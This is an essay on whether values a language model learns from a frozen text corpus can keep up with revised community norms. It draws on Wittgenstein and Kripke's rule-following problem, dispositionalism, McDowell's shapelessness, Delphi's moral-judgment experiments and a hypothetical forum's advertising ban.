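# Can values learned from a fixed body of text keep up with norms that communities keep revising?

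## The question and the rule-following problem behind it

In value learning, an AI system infers from data what people want or approve of, instead of having it written in by hand. For a chatbot, most of that data is text, such as web pages, books and forum threads, collected up to some cutoff date. After that date, people go on criticizing one another, dropping some rules, tightening others, and deciding cases that nobody had met before. Whether the learned values can keep up is partly an engineering question about how often to collect new text. It also depends on a philosophical question that predates computers, which is how far a finite set of past examples determines the correct way to go on in new cases.

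A norm is a shared standard by which a community treats conduct as acceptable or unacceptable. A correction is any response in which members of the community treat an act or a use of a word as wrong and show how to go on, such as a teacher's "no, look again" or a moderator's deletion with a note. A frozen corpus is a body of text collected up to a fixed date, with nothing added afterwards.

### How a language model gets its values

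A language model is a program that predicts text. In the first and largest stage of training, developers run it over the corpus and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that came next. Nobody marks anything as right or wrong at this stage. But the text is full of approval and disapproval, in advice columns, court reports and arguments under news stories, and to predict the next line of an argument well, a program has to learn a good deal about what people argue over.

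Then comes training on human judgments, which Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, lay out in its usual form. Developers first tune the model on examples of good answers. They have it produce two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. From many such choices they fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The fitting assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

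p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

so that equal scores mean a coin toss, and an answer with a lead of one point wins about 73% of the time. Finally the developers use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to push the language model towards answers with high scores. Some developers let written principles do part of the raters' work. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers against a list of such principles.

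Ratings and principles also date from a particular time, so a model trained on them can still go out of date. Raters also judge only a finite number of answers, while the reward model gives a definite score to every possible one. Stańczak and colleagues describe this with a term from economics, the incomplete contract, meaning an agreement that cannot provide for every circumstance. Their example is an instruction to show "no harmful bias", which leaves open what counts as harmful and what counts as bias. Many different scoring functions would fit the same ratings equally well but score unrated answers differently, and the ratings alone do not determine which function is correct. Philosophers had already found a similar problem in how people follow rules.

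### Wittgenstein's pupil

Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rules take up roughly sections 138 to 242 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). The best-known example is a pupil who has learned to write number series to order. Given the order "+2", he writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and his teacher has tested him up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because the pupil accepts all of them.

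Saying that the teacher meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000 does not settle the dispute. The teacher had not thought of that step in advance, nor of writing 1868 after 1866, nor of endlessly many others, and the two disagree about what follows from what the teacher did have in mind. Wittgenstein says it would be almost more correct to say that every step needs a new decision than that it needs an intuition. Explaining the order does not help much either, since an interpretation "still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". Section 201 states the resulting paradox. If any course of action can somehow accord with the rule, it can also conflict with it, and then there is neither accord nor conflict.

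Wittgenstein treats this as a misunderstanding to clear up. He writes that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what they call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases. A traveller goes by a signpost only where there is a custom of using signposts. Teachers bring pupils into such customs through examples, practice, and expressions of agreement, rejection and encouragement. Reasons come to an end sooner than one expects, and then a person can only say that this is what she does. In sections 241 and 242, he adds that people who share a language agree in their "form of life", and that communication requires agreement in judgments as well as in definitions.

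### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke used small numbers to make a sharper argument from these remarks. Scholars dispute whether Wittgenstein would have recognised the argument, and Kripke compared himself to an attorney presenting an argument as it had struck him (quoted in Reinikainen, 2024, *Kripke against Kripkenstein*). Philosophers therefore tend to credit it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein".

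Take a person who has done plenty of addition but has never added a number of 57 or more. There is nothing special about 57. Everyone has added only finitely many numbers, so everyone has some such limit, and Kripke picks a low one to keep the sums short. She now meets 68 + 57, works it out, and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. He has no quarrel with arithmetic, and agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. His suggestion is that by "plus" she never meant addition. She meant another function, "quus":

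x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Kripke acknowledges that the suggestion is wild. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and he spends the rest of the argument looking for that fact.

Her past answers, the obvious place to look, fit both addition and quus. She has said that 12 + 10 is 22 and that 56 + 56 is 112, and quus gives the same results. The two functions differ only when at least one of the numbers is 57 or more, and she has never added a number that large. Another forty years of sums would not help, because the sceptic can redefine quus so that it departs from addition just beyond the largest number she has handled.

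She will probably protest that she was following a rule, not a list of answers. To add x and y, she counted out x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushed the heaps together, and counted them all. The sceptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", where to quount a heap is to count it in the usual way unless it was made by joining two heaps, one of which held 57 or more, in which case the answer is 5. She has also quounted every heap she has ever counted. If she explains "count" by a further rule, he will reinterpret a word in that rule in the same way. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian 1989) gives the general reason why this cannot stop. Even directions she clearly remembers giving herself help to fix what she meant only if their words already have their ordinary meanings, which is what she set out to show.

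Simplicity looks more promising, since quus needs a special clause and plus does not, and scientists routinely choose the simpler of two hypotheses. *The paradox and the solution* (2020), a course handout, gives Kripke's reply, which compares the case to physics. Physicists settle for the simplest account that fits their observations because they cannot see electrons directly, and a being who could would not need to. Simplicity therefore helps people who cannot see a fact, but it presupposes that the fact exists. In the adder's case, the sceptic allows every fact to be considered and says that none of them is her having meant plus. The handout adds that someone who regards scientific theories as useful summaries, neither true nor false of anything behind the observations, can still prefer plus for its simplicity. But that person no longer claims that there was a fact about her meaning, which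 is rather close to the sceptic's position. The same reply applies to machine learning, where a bias towards simple functions is a large part of why models generalise at all. The bias explains why a model continues as it does, but not what would make that continuation the right one.

Past answers, inner instructions and simplicity are three of the ten candidates that *Kripke's Wittgenstein* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in the book. Others include mental images, a special feeling of meaning plus, and the workings of a calculator. The most debated candidate is the person's dispositions, the answers she would give if asked. Kripke objects that these are finite too, and that they concern what she would say, not what she should say. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* reduces the argument to two premises: no facts about her determine that "+" means addition rather than quus, and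 if none do, then it is not true that she means addition. If she meant nothing definite in the past, she means nothing definite now. Nothing in the reasoning was peculiar to her or to "plus", so it also follows that nobody means anything by any word, a conclusion Kripke called "insane and intolerable".

### What the sceptic grants

This problem resembles David Hume's worry about induction, which is that the sun's having risen every day so far doesn't guarantee that it will rise tomorrow. *The paradox and the solution* calls the analogy obvious, since in both cases people rely on something in the past to justify the next step, and the sceptic denies that it can. The two problems differ in what the doubter concedes. Somebody who worries about the sunrise lacks information that tomorrow morning will supply, but the adder lacks no information, because her sceptic grants that her memory is perfect,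 that her arithmetic is faultless, and that she can inspect everything she ever did or thought.

*Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024) quotes Kripke to the effect that even an omniscient being, with access to all the facts, would not find one that separates the plus hypothesis from the quus hypothesis. If the sceptic is right, there was no fact about what the adder meant for her to find out. Blackburn (1984) likewise takes the sceptic's function to be forcing people to rethink what kind of fact meaning is, and sees no argument here about certainty. Hannah Ginsborg disagrees, holding that an argument about knowledge is central to Kripke's reasoning. She argues that the adder cannot know how she ought to go on, and that someone who does not know this means nothing by her words. Even on Ginsborg's version, the argument ends in a conclusion about meaning itself.

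Engineers who test whether a model generalises to new data are mostly asking a question like Hume's about induction. They have an answer key, or expect to get one, and want to know whether the model's answers will match it. The rule-following problem is about what makes the answers in the key correct, given that they are only one way of continuing the examples.

Kripke's own answer, or the one he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, stops looking for a fact about the individual and asks when people are entitled to say that someone means plus. According to *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are entitled when her answers agree with the community's in enough cases, especially the simple ones, and when her mistakes look like slips in adding, unlike the answer 5. Kripke's illustration is a grocer who reads "five red apples" and hands over one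 apple for each numeral up to five. Customers can deal with him, and saying that he means five by "five" is useful because it distinguishes him from grocers they cannot deal with. A Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth has only his own confidence to go by, so nothing he does can count as an error until there are other people around to disagree with him. On this account, agreement is still not the missing fact about what someone means, and nothing deeper explains why people agree as they do. Reinikainen argues, from asides scattered through the book, that Kripke did not accept this solution himself and leaned towards treating meaning plus as a basic state of mind that nothing further explains.

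Two papers from 2026 apply the argument to language models. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that output can fit a pattern without following a rule, because rule-following requires a practice where other people can evaluate, correct and justify the performance. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) treat the training data as the finite history of use in Kripke's story. They observe that a speaker answers to an ongoing practice, while a model under test faces only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". In their addition tests, models added almost perfectly at the lengths used in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers, much as a quus-user's would.

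That result is less close to Kripke's problem than it looks. Everybody agrees on the right answer to a forty-digit sum, and a better model, or the same model with a calculator, will produce it. The collapse was a failure to meet an existing standard, and better engineering can fix it. The sceptic's problem would remain even if a model added flawlessly at every length anyone tried. The two papers also leave open whether people who correct a model during its training bring it into a practice, at least for a while. Norms pose a further problem that the arithmetic example hides, because sometimes nobody has the right answer yet.

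### A forum that bans advertising

The argument applies to ordinary words as well as to numbers. Boghossian points out that if someone means horse by "horse", there are endlessly many truths about how she ought to apply the word. She ought to apply it to horses in Imperial Armenia and on Alpha Centauri, for example, and never to cows. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, discusses Kripke's word "tabair", which applies to tables everywhere except at the foot of the Eiffel Tower, where it applies to chairs. If a person has never been to Paris, their past use of the word "table" fits either meaning, table or tabair. People state their norms in words of this kind, and a ban on advertising covers whatever the word "advertising" applies to.

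Suppose an online forum about kitchen equipment bans advertising. A developer trains a model on all its threads up to January 2024, including moderators' rulings and members' complaints. In those threads, the moderators delete posts in which shops promote their own goods, and posts that manufacturers paid members to write about products the members had never tried. They leave up members' enthusiastic reviews of things they have bought, including the affiliate links in those reviews, which earn the reviewer a small commission when a reader buys. When somebody complained about the links in 2022, a moderator replied that they were fine.

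During 2024 the moderators begin to forbid affiliate links. This is a changed norm, because the community now rules differently on a case it had already decided. The model's answers still permit the links. They are out of date rather than based on a misreading, since they were correct in January 2024. In principle, the fix is to train the model on newer threads in which the moderators delete the links and explain why. Stańczak and colleagues list two techniques for this: model editing, which changes particular things in a trained model, and continual learning, which keeps the training going. Researchers can measure how well such methods work without addressing scepticism about rules.

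Then members start to post product reviews that an AI system wrote. One member, who has never touched a certain kettle, asks a chatbot for three hundred words in praise of it and posts the result. Nobody paid her and she has nothing to sell. This is an open case, meaning one that the community has not ruled on and that, people say, its past rulings do not settle. If advertising is promotion that a seller writes or orders, the review stays, but if it is praise for a product from anyone except a customer who has used it, the review goes. Both readings fit every ruling in the corpus, which bans shops' posts and paid posts and allows members' own reviews, even with links. They disagree only about the kettle review, just as plus and quus agree up to 56 and disagree at 57.

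The forum is worse off than the adder in one respect. Quus is absurd and no one would act on it, but a thoughtful moderator might give either reading of the ban.

More text does not help here, because nobody has yet written the text that would settle the case. Last week's threads contain the kettle review and some bickering about it. The newer rulings against affiliate links don't help either, because they concern payment, and nobody was paid for the kettle review. A good model might still guess from the moderators' temperament how they will rule, and put the odds of deletion at 80%. That forecast can be checked against what the moderators do next month, but it does not show that the ban already required deletion. The reward model will still score "yes, post it" against "no, don't" as definitely as it scores anything else. Some people will deny that the case is open. They think past rulings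 carry more than a list of outcomes, perhaps a purpose from which the answer follows, and if they are right, a good enough reader of the corpus could have worked it out.

In 2025 the moderators delete the kettle review and rule that the ban has always meant that only people who have used a product may praise it. They also remove some posts from 2023 in which members had copied praise from a catalogue, though nobody had objected at the time. If the moderators are right about what the ban had always meant, those posts were against the norm in January 2024, yet everything in the corpus fitted the other reading equally well. Later settlement is the idea that a later ruling helps determine what the norm required before the ruling was made. If later rulings do this, even a complete record of everything written on the forum by the cutoff leaves part of the norm at the cutoff undetermined, because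 some of what determines it had not happened yet.

A suspicious member will say that the moderators changed the rule and presented the change as interpretation. Surely that sometimes happens. If they had announced that the ban had always covered affiliate links, the moderator's reply from 2022 would contradict them, and the norm would have changed whatever they claimed. But no earlier ruling contradicts them on the catalogue posts.

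Some philosophers have defended the corresponding idea about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports George Wilson's view that what people mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time", along with the replies that this risks collapsing into subjectivism and that the sceptic can attack it just as he attacked the original picture. Another response draws on a remark about reading in *Philosophical Investigations*. A pupil who is learning to read aloud gets a word right, apparently by accident. He then gets the following words right too, and the teacher says that now he can read. Wittgenstein says it makes no sense to ask whether the pupil was already reading at that first word unless somebody defines "the first word read". Perhaps asking whether the ban covered catalogue praise in January 2024 is similar. If so, the moderators laid down the definition that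 gives the question an answer, rather than uncovering or reversing anything.

The forum's three problems therefore depend on the philosophy to very different degrees. A frozen model will get a changed norm wrong even if Kripke's sceptic is entirely mistaken. The problem of open cases requires only the modest claim that past rulings sometimes don't decide a new case. The problem of later settlement requires the much stronger claim that what a norm requires today can depend on what people do tomorrow. An engineer who rejects that claim can still take the other two problems seriously.

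### Five views

Some people think recorded text is enough, because past conduct, read with ordinary good sense, already fixes most of what a norm requires. They think a model needs little more than a new corpus now and then. On the community view, what a norm requires depends on the corrections that members keep giving one another, and no record can replace those corrections. Supporters of continual feedback accept that a frozen model falls behind, and they propose updating it repeatedly after release from people's new judgments. Supporters of deliberative updating want the people concerned to revise the system's stated principles through organised discussion, because separate verdicts contain too little of the reasoning behind them. Others think keeping up is the wrong aim, since communities have often been wrong, and that an AI system should aim at better norms than the ones people have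 now.

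## The view that recorded text holds enough

People who think recorded text is enough claim that it is evidence of something that also covers cases the text never mentions, and that a model trained on enough text acquires this too. No thread in the kitchen forum's corpus mentions a kettle review written by a chatbot, for example, but on their view the threads are evidence of something that covers such reviews. Dispositionalism, the best-developed straight answer to Kripke's sceptic, offers an account of what that something is.

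### What people would say if asked

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. In its simple form, dispositionalism holds that a person means addition by "plus" because she is disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke's adder has never worked out 68 + 57, but there is already a truth about what she would answer, and it isn't 5. Her dispositions therefore cover cases that her past answers do not.

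A dispositionalist can apply the same idea to the forum. On this reading, the ban on advertising in January 2024 required whatever the moderators were then disposed to rule, and their recorded rulings are evidence of those dispositions. A trained model also has dispositions, since its fixed internal numbers determine the probability of every answer to every prompt it can take in. If training has made its dispositions match the moderators', the model will rule as they would have, even on posts unlike any in the corpus.

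Kripke's first objection is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that the adder would die before hearing them read aloud. She has no disposition to add those, so the sceptic redefines quus to depart from addition only there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Blackburn replies that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that can't arise in practice. A glass would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone got it there. Similarly, the adder has an extended disposition to give the answer she would reach by repeating her usual procedures often enough.

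One objection in the encyclopedia is that using a procedure is already following a rule, which is what needs explaining. Boghossian adds that the glass could be physically the same on Alpha Centauri as on Earth, whereas a person doing addition might need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude from this that she is capable of becoming world champion.

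This objection is much weaker against the forum case than against arithmetic, because moderators can read any post a member is likely to write. The kettle review, for example, is three hundred words long.

Error is a more serious problem. Suppose someone always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix what she means, then she means some odd function by "+" and has computed it correctly. Jared Warren (2020) tries to separate mistakes from meaning by counting only stable dispositions in normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing is interfering with the person's thinking, such as drink, exhaustion or chemicals in the air. Her disposition to add is stable if, as the number of questions grows,

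(answers other than the sum) / (answers that give the sum) → 0

so that occasional slips do not count against her. The encyclopedia's authors reply that someone could meet this condition while meaning a quus-like function and getting it persistently wrong. To exclude that person, Warren would have to say that in normal situations people mean addition, which is circular. A dispositionalist can fairly answer that this assumes what is in dispute, since on this view there is nothing more to meaning addition than having the right disposition. But the person who never carries is still a difficulty. She may be sober and well rested, and she goes on answering 28.

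The forum could easily have a problem like this. Suppose its moderators, even on their best days, delete newcomers' posts that they would leave up if a long-standing member had written them. They would be embarrassed to see the two sets of posts side by side. A model that learns their dispositions learns the favouritism along with the ban, unless someone can say which of those dispositions belong to the norm.

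The last objection is that dispositions concern what people would say, while meaning concerns what they should say. The usual reply is to deny that meaning concerns what people should say. Everyone accepts that if "green" means green, then it is correct to apply it to an object if and only if the object is green. Paul Horwich, who has developed dispositionalism systematically, is among those who think that "correct" here merely sorts uses into two kinds, such as true and false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) describes the debate that followed. A duty to apply "green" to every green object would be impossible to fulfil, so some defenders of normativity say instead that a speaker may apply the word to a thing if and only if it is green. Others insist that correctness is normative by its nature, and there is little consensus.

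The sorting reply may be enough for a model. The forum already bans advertising, so the word "advertising" doesn't have to supply an "ought" of its own. The model only has to separate advertising from other posts as the moderators would. This doesn't resolve the favouritism, because the question there is which way of sorting posts counts.

### Whether there is a pattern to learn

Even if the moderators' dispositions fix the norm, a learner has to acquire them from a finite number of examples. John McDowell's essay "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) gives a reason to doubt that an outsider could do so. McDowell was arguing against philosophers who split an evaluative word into a feature anybody could detect and an attitude towards it. If they were right, someone without the attitude could still learn where the word applies by tracking the feature.

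McDowell replied that there may be no such feature. Two acts cannot differ in kindness without differing in some other way, a relation that philosophers call supervenience. But kind acts may still have nothing in common that one could state without the idea of kindness. On the forum, a member might be pushy by posting five times in a day, by posting once under somebody's request for sympathy, or by praising a toaster too warmly. Someone using a tally of posts, links and adjectives might never group these acts together, though regular members see at once why they belong together.

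Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* examines this idea, which philosophers call shapelessness. McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the later literature either. Väyrynen distinguishes a weak reading, in which the neutral description is not part of an evaluative word's meaning, from a strong reading, in which no neutral description unifies the cases at all. Philosophical arguments that use shapelessness depend on the strong reading. Väyrynen argues that if the strong reading is true of evaluative words, it is probably true of many others. For instance, people may be unable to group the cases that "pain" or "belief" covers without using psychological words.

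The best-known reply comes from Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They argue that people learn evaluative words from finitely many examples and largely agree when applying them to new cases. This success would be a miracle if the examples had nothing in common at the descriptive level, so there must be a pattern, even if nobody can write it down. They illustrate how closely moral judgment follows descriptive facts with a man who breaks a promise. People think he did wrong, then decide he did right when they learn that he did it to save a life. When they learn that many more people died as a result, they return to their first view. Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), a limited defence of shapelessness, takes up their further charge that shapelessness contradicts the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things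 are.

A follower of McDowell can accept that learners pick up something common to the cases but deny that everyone can see it. Perhaps children learn to recognise kindness by coming to care about what kind people care about. That would explain how they recognise it in new cases without assuming a pattern that people who lack this concern could also see.

If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a machine could learn a norm from enough neutral descriptions with verdicts attached. If McDowell is right, that method may fail, and a filter using link counts and account ages will never pick out exactly the pushy posts. But a language model has more to learn from, because the people who wrote its corpus shared the outlook and used its vocabulary, calling one post "pushy" and another "fair enough". The model can learn their groupings from how they talk, which may or may not amount to understanding.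 McDowell's argument does cast doubt on writing out the learned grouping as neutral rules and relying on them from then on, because when the members' outlook shifts, the grouping may shift in ways that no neutral rule covers.

The pattern argument also shows only that some pattern exists, which isn't enough for a machine learner, because the same examples fit infinitely many patterns, just as plus and quus both fit the adder's past sums. People converge on one pattern because they find the same things similar, but a machine may not share their sense of similarity.

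### Which pattern the learner picks

What a machine treats as similar depends on its inductive bias, the preferences among patterns that come from its design rather than its data. Addition experiments by Barman and colleagues give an idea of how much this matters. Accuracy collapsed on numbers longer than those in the training sums, so they repeated the training with various aids, counting an answer as right only if every digit was right. One aid added numerical information about each number to its ordinary text form. Another, an "abacus" scaffold, labelled each digit with its column but contained nothing about carrying.

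| Model and set-up | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that range | Correct at 1–2 digits more | Correct at 3–4 digits more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, number features | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, abacus scaffold | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, plain | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
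| Lucie-7B, number features | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

These are small models working without a calculator, and Barman and colleagues grant that stronger biases or tools may extend the limit. Still, across the three Qwen rows, the same kind of training sums led to very different continuations depending on how the experimenters had set the model up, so the sums alone did not determine which one the model produced. The abacus version looks best only because there is already an answer key for 24-digit sums.

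Nobody has an answer key for the kettle review. Two models with different designs, trained on the same threads, could reach opposite verdicts on it, and nothing in the threads would show which had continued the norm correctly. An architecture's preference for simple patterns would answer Kripke's challenge only if simplicity were part of what makes a continuation correct.

The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, and that the best interpretation of a person's words assigns them the most natural meanings that fit how she uses them. On this view, "plus" means addition rather than quaddition because quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", the extra clause that makes the answer 5 for large numbers. If so, a learner that favored more natural meanings would tend to be right as well as predictable. Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness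 covers both the properties in scientific laws and mathematical functions. Others point out that speakers know what they mean by "plus" without working out which hypothesis about themselves is simplest.

Even if Lewis's proposal survives those objections, it may not help the moderators. Their ban can be read as aimed at sellers or at anyone who hasn't used the product. Neither reading switches to a different rule at an arbitrary point, as quus does, and it's hard to see why either would be more natural.

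Learning theory offers another way to get from finite data to general rules. A learner can start by assuming that a universal claim is true and give it up at the first counterexample. It will then settle on the right answer after at most one change of mind, though it may never know that it has. Barman and colleagues reply that this guarantee assumes the words keep a constant meaning as the evidence grows, which is what the sceptic disputes. With norms, the assumption can fail even without the sceptic's argument. "Affiliate links are fine" was true on the forum in 2022 and false by the end of 2024.

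### Delphi and GPT-4

The most thorough single attempt to test how well learning from examples works in practice is Delphi, a system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on 1.7 million judgments that paid online workers had made about everyday situations. They presented the system in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, together with a public demonstration that drew more than four million queries.

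Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, restate the case for learning from examples. They argue that general principles conflict and often offer no way to resolve the conflict. For example, lying to protect a loved one's feelings breaks one rule but follows another. Examples from many people also leave less room for the researchers' own values. They trace the method to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a philosopher could discover people's underlying morals by collecting their judgements on many cases.

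Delphi's answers show the kind of reversals that Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong again. On cases kept out of training, it matched the workers' judgments 92.8% of the time. With only 0.1% of the training examples, at most about 1,700 judgments, it reached 86.9%. Variety also helped more than quantity. A training set that mixed plain examples such as "speaking" with detailed ones such as "speaking loudly in a library" gave 89.7%, against 87.1% for a set of plain examples seven times as large. These judgments evidently follow a pattern, and a model already trained on a great deal of text needs few examples to learn most of it.

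GPT-4, without special training, matched the workers 79.5% of the time. That model came out in 2023, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting limitation is that the test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases. The result shows that Delphi can fill in gaps between judgments that similar people made at about the same time, but not how it would fare on a matter about which those people later changed their minds. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that most tests of models' ethics have much the same form.

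Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that even a perfect model of this sort could only mimic a particular population at the moment when researchers collected its judgments. They regard ethics as something that people keep forming through debate and dissent from accepted norms, so an average of existing opinions cannot replace the debate. They also question the data being averaged. Much of it comes from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and some of the verdicts aren't moral ones, such as Delphi's verdict that it is bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy.

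Jiang and colleagues concede much of this in their later account of Delphi. They now describe the system as predicting the judgments of US participants, who were mainly white and educated, and they report pervasive biases and poor cultural awareness. These biases illustrate the error problem, since a worker's prejudice may be as stable as her other dispositions. They propose adding top-down principles to correct the bottom-up pattern, as Rawls came to recommend. That could remove some prejudices, but it would not bring the workers' judgments up to date.

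Matthew Barnett (2023) made a broader claim about general-purpose models in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, had worried that it would be hard to specify a function that picks out the outcomes people value. Barnett argued that GPT-4 already came close to being such a function, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. People could also inspect its answers.

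Barnett expects the institute to reply that the difficulty was always getting an AI to care about human values, not to understand them. Barnett agrees that caring is a separate problem and does not claim that GPT-4 cares. Whether text holds enough is a question about understanding, and on that question Barnett's argument is fairly persuasive about the values people held when they wrote the text. But the average person in Barnett's comparison has kept following the news since 2023 and revises her judgments over time. A frozen model would have to be able to do the same to match her for long.

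### Learning how norms change

The corpus may hold the means of keeping up with changing norms, because it records people revising their verdicts as well as making them. Judges overrule earlier judges and give reasons. Forum members argue that a rule has had effects nobody foresaw, and moderators sometimes give way. A model that learned how people revise rulings could derive new ones from old rulings, new facts and fresh objections. That ability would stay useful longer than a learned mapping from cases to verdicts, which goes out of date. Given this month's news in its prompt, the frozen model would work out what the community will now say. This is the strongest argument for the view, because it makes the date of the corpus matter much less.

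Some evidence suggests that text in a prompt can shift a model's verdicts considerably. GPT-3 matched the Delphi workers 60.2% of the time unaided and 82.8% when Jiang and colleagues put examples in its prompt, with no further training. However, those examples illustrated norms that the workers already held, so the improvement is not evidence that the model can adjust when norms are revised.

A model may also fail to apply a rule that its prompt states. Barman and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a procedure for deciding whether every number in a sequence was positive. The procedure improved its accuracy on short and medium-length sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. In another test, Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 word problems. It applied the formula correctly to new quantities in 181 of those problems, but in only 90 when the experimenters made the numbers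 much harder to work with. These failures probably matter less for forum rulings, which rarely require long calculations.

A harder problem is that the model has to learn the method of revision from finitely many revisions. Suppose the forum has tightened its rules four times, each time after a respected member complained that money was corrupting the reviews. Those episodes fit both "tighten the rules when money corrupts reviews" and "tighten the rules when a respected member complains". The two methods give different results when a newcomer makes the complaint. Kripke's adder had the same problem when she explained "plus" by "count" and the sceptic asked what she meant by "count". The method can change as well. A forum whose moderators have always decided among themselves may start holding votes, and then a model that has learned the moderators' temperament has learned about people who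 no longer make the decisions.

For the prompt to include this news, someone must also notice that the moderators have begun deleting affiliate links and write it down, and that report is text from after the cutoff. The view still mostly holds if only occasional reports like this are needed, but if it requires a steady supply of members' latest verdicts, it has become a proposal for continual feedback.

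### The forum's three cases

Affiliate links are only a small problem for this view. The moderators' dispositions changed during 2024, so the corpus is evidence of dispositions they no longer have, but one line in the prompt is enough to correct the model.

The kettle review is more interesting, because dispositionalism supplies a test for whether the case was open. If each moderator had been shown the review in January 2024, nearly all of them might have deleted it, whatever their mood and however the question was put. Then the ban already covered it, and a good enough reader of the threads could have discovered that. Or the moderators might have split, or answered one way after a discussion of paid posts and the other way after a discussion of honest enthusiasm. Then they had no stable disposition for the threads to be evidence of. A model's forecast of an 80% chance of deletion does not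 distinguish these situations, because it could reflect either 80% confidence that the moderators agree or an accurate estimate that four out of five would vote to delete. How often communities lack a stable disposition matters more to this view than anything Kripke's sceptic says.

A dispositionalist denies that a later ruling can settle what the ban required for the catalogue posts. What it required in January 2024 depends on the moderators' dispositions at that time. When they declare in 2025 what the ban has always meant, their claim about the past may be false. If in 2023 they would have read the copied praise and left it up, they have changed the norm, even if they sincerely deny it.

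This makes a complete snapshot possible in principle, since nothing after the cutoff can change what the norm required before it. It also means a sufficiently good model of the 2024 forum could be used to correct the moderators about what their rule used to require. Lawyers who argue from what a statute meant when parliament passed it make the same kind of claim, and courts sometimes accept it.

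## The view that continuing correction settles what a norm requires

A dispositionalist thinks that what the forum's ban on advertising requires depends on how its moderators were disposed to rule in January 2024. On the community view, it depends instead on the corrections that members and moderators keep giving one another. Versions of this view differ on what a correction does. When the moderators delete the kettle review in 2025, they may be discovering that the ban already covered it, or their ruling may be what makes the ban cover it. A good enough reader of the old threads could have worked out beforehand that the ban covered the review only if it already did.

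### Correction as discovery

Philip Pettit thinks that correction mostly reveals what was already so. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, he imagines creatures much like people, except that they cannot yet follow rules, and asks how they would come to do so. They start with an ability that pigeons share. Once a trainer has conditioned a pigeon to peck at triangular doors, it also pecks at new ones, whatever their colour. But it cannot try to get triangles right, because it has beliefs only about particular doors and none about triangularity. Pettit's creatures go further because they hunt and gather together. To propose a hunt for a certain kind of animal, which they call a "tigroo", they have to think about the kind as well as the animals in front of them.

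Pettit argues that these creatures still aren't following a rule. If each one says "tigroo" whenever it feels inclined to, it can't be wrong, and two creatures who disagree may just walk away. But creatures who teach and learn from one another assume that they are all tracking the same kind. When two of them disagree, they conclude that at least one is wrong and that something, such as distance or poor eyesight, must be hindering it. The obvious way to find out which one is wrong is to ask others. A creature in the minority then gives way because the others are more likely to be seeing properly, not merely to keep the peace.

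Pettit is chiefly concerned with basic properties, the ones that people recognise but cannot define. A thing has such a property if and only if competent observers would take it to have that property when nothing hinders them. People discover these properties rather than invent them, and a whole generation can miss one because of a hindrance that only later becomes obvious. Pettit's example is a recent suggestion that people have evolved greater sensitivity to violet, which would explain why the colour began to appear in paintings only in the 1860s.

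Pettit makes an exception for matters of convention. Whether a telephone booth counts as a "box" is up to the people who use the word, so the majority cannot be wrong about it. And if people keep disagreeing about some cases, they may conclude that the property isn't defined there, as with borderline baldness.

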